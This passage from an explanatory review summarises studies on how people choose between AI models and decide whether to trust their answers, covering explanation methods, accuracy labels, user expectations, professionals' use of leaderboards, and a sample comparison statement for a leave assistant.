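The type of explanation mattered more than the conversation. Before the conversation, participants chose correctly 76% to 80% of the time with a method called Grad-CAM, but only 20% to 24% of the time with Integrated Gradients. Guessing would give 33%, so Integrated Gradients seems to have misled them. EMCEE raised correct choices with Integrated Gradients to 44%. It also raised participants' trust in those explanations from 3.85 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale, although they still chose the wrong classifier more than half the time.

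Only five people tested each combination of group and method. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test whether people understood the explanations, so they selected pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible ones. The study therefore shows that people can learn to read an informative explanation, but not how often real explanations are informative enough for choosing a model.

### Accuracy labels in a simulated market

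Buyers are more likely to see a score than an explanation. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people use scores. In economics, a lemon is a product whose defects the buyer can't see before buying it.

The 330 participants each made 30 yes-or-no decisions: ten about whether a skin mark was cancerous, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents, whether it came from the participant or the AI system. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right. A new set of ten systems then replaced the old one, so nobody could find one good system and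 stay with it.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and participants weren't told how many. Some saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy label for each. The label was about 90% for every good system and a third of the bad ones, and about 65% for the rest, so a high label could mislead, like a benchmark score that doesn't carry over to the buyer's own task. Each of these six groups had 50 members. A seventh group of 30 faced nine bad systems but also saw a label for data quality, which identified the one good system with certainty.

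These figures determine how often a delegated decision would be right:

| Bad systems out of ten | System chosen at random | System with a 90% label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% right on their own. Someone with that accuracy should delegate with or without labels in the first market, only with labels in the second, and never in the third.

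Labels made people choose better systems. They cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system by about 90% in the first market, 60% in the second and 55% in the third. Out of every ten decisions, participants with labels got about 1.2 more right in the first market and 0.8 more in the second. The gain of 0.3 in the third could easily have been due to chance.

But the labels had no clear effect on how often people delegated. Across the groups with and without labels, participants delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They adjusted in the right direction but not nearly enough. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three, underestimated it when there were six or nine, and hardly improved over the 30 rounds.

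People with full information almost never picked a bad system, and they got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people without labels in the same market. Surprisingly, they still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could see which system had 90% accuracy. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had delegated everything, which equals about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems, but the study didn't measure any of these.

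It's unclear how far the 57.7% applies elsewhere. The study tested full information only where nine out of ten systems were bad, and seeing nine bad systems may have put people off the good one. The bad systems were also unrealistic, because a system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions would be very useful to anyone who did the opposite of what it said. And no seller in the study could choose which results to publish, as developers of language models often can.

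The more useful finding for choosing a leave assistant is that an imperfect score helped as long as good systems were reasonably common. The score didn't help people judge whether to use a system at all.

### What people infer from a few answers

People who have no scores, or ignore them, usually try a model on a few questions and generalize from the results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They argue that a model's performance in use depends on which questions people decide to give it:

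$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f)$$

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of question *x* among the questions people give to model *f*, and *t*(*x*, *f*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. An ordinary benchmark uses the same mix of questions for every model. Here the mix depends on the model, because people have different expectations of different models.

A stronger model can then do worse than a weaker one. In an example from the study, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus, which people would expect to be easier. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users of the second see it solve an advanced problem and give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model gets a third of its questions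 wrong.

As with the leave assistants, whether the second model is worse depends on the penalty for errors. With 100 questions of each kind and a penalty of *c* points per wrong answer, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 200 − 100*c*. The second, stronger model is therefore worse only if *c* is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

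Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions they didn't revise it, so the researchers increasingly used pairs that seemed likely to prompt a change. Participants were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

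The group trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict these reactions. Shown a new pair of questions where people's estimates changed and one where they didn't, it could tell which was which 81% of the time. The group then used BERT's predictions in place of people to assess eight models on 500 pairs of questions. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers the second question correctly and 0 if not, and let *b* be the predicted belief that it will. With the penalty *c*, the score is

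$$\frac{\sum \big[\,y\,b + c\,(1-y)(1-b)\,\big]}{\sum \big[\,y + c\,(1-y)\,\big]}$$

so a model does well if people expect its successes and its failures. A person who faces a penalty of *c* should use the model only when its chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), the same threshold as for a model deciding whether to abstain. The table shows four of the eight models:

| Model | Threshold 50% (*c* = 1) | Threshold 90% (*c* = 9) | Threshold 99% (*c* = 99) |
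|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models at a threshold of 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence. In one case, Llama-2 correctly tracked which soccer player was in which position, then failed an almost identical puzzle.

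The reversal is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than it looks. At the 99% threshold, the scores of all eight models lie between 0.379 and 0.392, a narrow range for 500 pairs. The formula also divides by a total that grows with the number of mistakes, so making fewer mistakes does not in itself improve a model's score. At high penalties, the score mostly measures how far people expect the mistakes a model makes. Suppose GPT-4 gets 20% of the questions wrong and Alpaca 60% (these figures are invented). If we read the 99% scores as the share of mistakes that people would expect, GPT-4 would make an unexpected mistake on about 12% of questions and Alpaca on about 36%, so GPT-4 would still be the safer choice.

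All eight models are now several generations old, and people's expectations may have changed as they gained experience with chatbots, so the ranking is of little use for judging current models. A comparison should still point out mistakes that users wouldn't expect, because users won't check for those.

### How professionals choose

People who work with models every day don't necessarily use published comparisons much. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*. The researchers distrusted leaderboard rankings, but those familiar with the rankings used them as a rough guide. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one estimated that 90% of choices were made this way. Another had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Seven also wanted leaderboards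 to show what each model costs.

Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, so some of the distrust may be a first reaction to something the interviewer had just shown them.

The participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. That preference is questionable for someone who mainly fears wrong answers. Votes don't directly measure accuracy, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, also points out.

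For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. The interviewees were comfortable using scores to compare models, but mostly to rule out models that scored low. A high score wasn't enough for a company to choose a model. People in product development and policy often found public benchmarks too different from their real tasks, so they built their own tests or used other kinds of evaluation.

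Neither sample supports a claim about professionals in general. Even if the eight researchers had been a random sample, seven out of eight would be compatible with any true share from 47% to nearly 100%. But Sadeghi and colleagues recruited them through one Canadian university and personal contacts, and five were doctoral students. Hardy and colleagues found their participants, all in the United States, through professional networks, social media and recommendations from other participants. Interviews like these are good at uncovering reasons that a questionnaire might miss, but they can't show how common those reasons are, or whether asking a colleague leads to a better choice than reading a leaderboard.

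Some professionals might use rankings more if they could adapt them to their own work. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 Arena votes and found that about 30% of the requests concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those contests, although the answers barely differed. Rankings varied by subject. For example, the model minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics.

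The group built a tool that lets users select topics, give some of them double weight and read the underlying requests. Ten people with experience in AI then used it to choose one of ten models for a particular job. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics that mattered for the job. Another saw that Kimi had won every contest in one category of math teaching, but ignored the result because there were so few.

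Participants liked seeing why a model ranked where it did, and one reported feeling more confident. But nobody checked whether the models they chose were better for their jobs than the ones they would have chosen otherwise. A tool like this also makes it easy to keep adjusting the topics until a favorite model ranks first. A company can guard against that by fixing its topics and weights before it looks at the ranking.

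### Deciding whether to rely on one answer

Once a company has chosen a model, its staff have to decide which answers to believe. There is much more research on this decision than on the choice of model, but it doesn't settle questions about that choice. For example, a link to the leave policy can help an employee notice that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which of two assistants is wrong less often.

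In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system that judged whether factual claims were true or false. Each participant saw eight claims, along with the system's verdict on each and how certain it was, and could open two documents on which the verdict was based. One group also received a written explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third neither. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The system was wrong on half of the claims.

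They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to how often they used it. Asked what each decision was based on, they named the documents most often:

| Source of information | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Documents | 68% |
| Explanation | 52% |
| The system's verdict | 41% |
| The system's stated certainty | 31% |
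| Own knowledge | 20% |

Two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that gave only links to outside sources, people clicked them 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues think their participants opened more partly because the documents were on the same screen. Written explanations partly replaced the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

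The experiment shows what people used and said they valued, but not how much worse they would have done without the documents, because every participant could read them. The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Some found documents with statistics more believable, but the presence of statistics is a weak reason to trust a text of unknown origin.

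The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. In this study, people used the verdict in 63% of cases when the system's certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Warren and colleagues also review earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers. These signals help only if the model is less certain when it is wrong, and often it isn't. Explanations can also mislead. Sun (2026), who also worked on the fact-checking study, points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be clear and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

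The two decisions also interact, because the number of mistakes people act on is the number of wrong answers multiplied by the share of them that people accept. If one assistant gives 8 wrong answers per 100 and staff accept 36% of them, as in the fact-checking study, they will act on about 2.9. If another gives only 4 wrong answers per 100 but words them so confidently that staff accept 90%, they will act on about 3.6. Staff would then act on slightly more mistakes from the more accurate assistant, so a company should also test how often its staff notice each assistant's mistakes.

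### A statement for users

None of these experiments tested a written comparison of two language models. A company could test one by randomly splitting a group of staff in half, giving one half the usual table of scores and the other a fuller statement, then asking everyone to choose an assistant for jobs where the better one is known. Detecting an increase in correct choices from 50% to 65% with 80% power would require about 170 people in each half.

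Until someone runs such a test, the findings above suggest what to include. The statement below uses the earlier 500-item result. The kinds of errors and test details are also invented.

> We gave assistants A and B the same 500 questions that staff had sent to the personnel office. A answered 400 correctly and B answered 380. A's lead is 4 answers in every 100, but because of chance the real lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8, so we only slightly prefer A. Of A's 100 wrong answers, 60 missed an exception, such as the rules for part-time staff, and 40 miscounted days. Of B's 120, 95 missed an exception and 25 miscounted days. Some of the counting mistakes were on very simple questions, so even an answer that looks easy may be wrong. We tested the versions available on December 1, with the current leave policy attached and the default settings. Each assistant answered each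 question once, and personnel officers checked the answers against the policy. We did not test follow-up questions, languages other than English or later versions. Neither assistant revealed anyone's personal data, but 500 questions are too few to rule out that this happens up to about 6 times in 1,000. The paragraph of the policy behind each answer appears next to it, and we recommend reading it before you book anything.

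The statement gives counts as well as percentages, so readers can see how small the difference is. "Almost nothing to about 8" is the paired 95% interval in plain words. Shortening the statement to "A is significantly better" would be wrong, since the result was borderline.

The warning about simple questions is there because people tend to assume that a model that can answer a hard question can answer an easy one. Some readers may care more about the breakdown of errors than the overall lead. A made fewer mistakes about exceptions, which matter to part-time staff, while B miscounted days less often. If the company wants to recommend different assistants to different groups, it should first test whether these differences recur on new questions of each kind.
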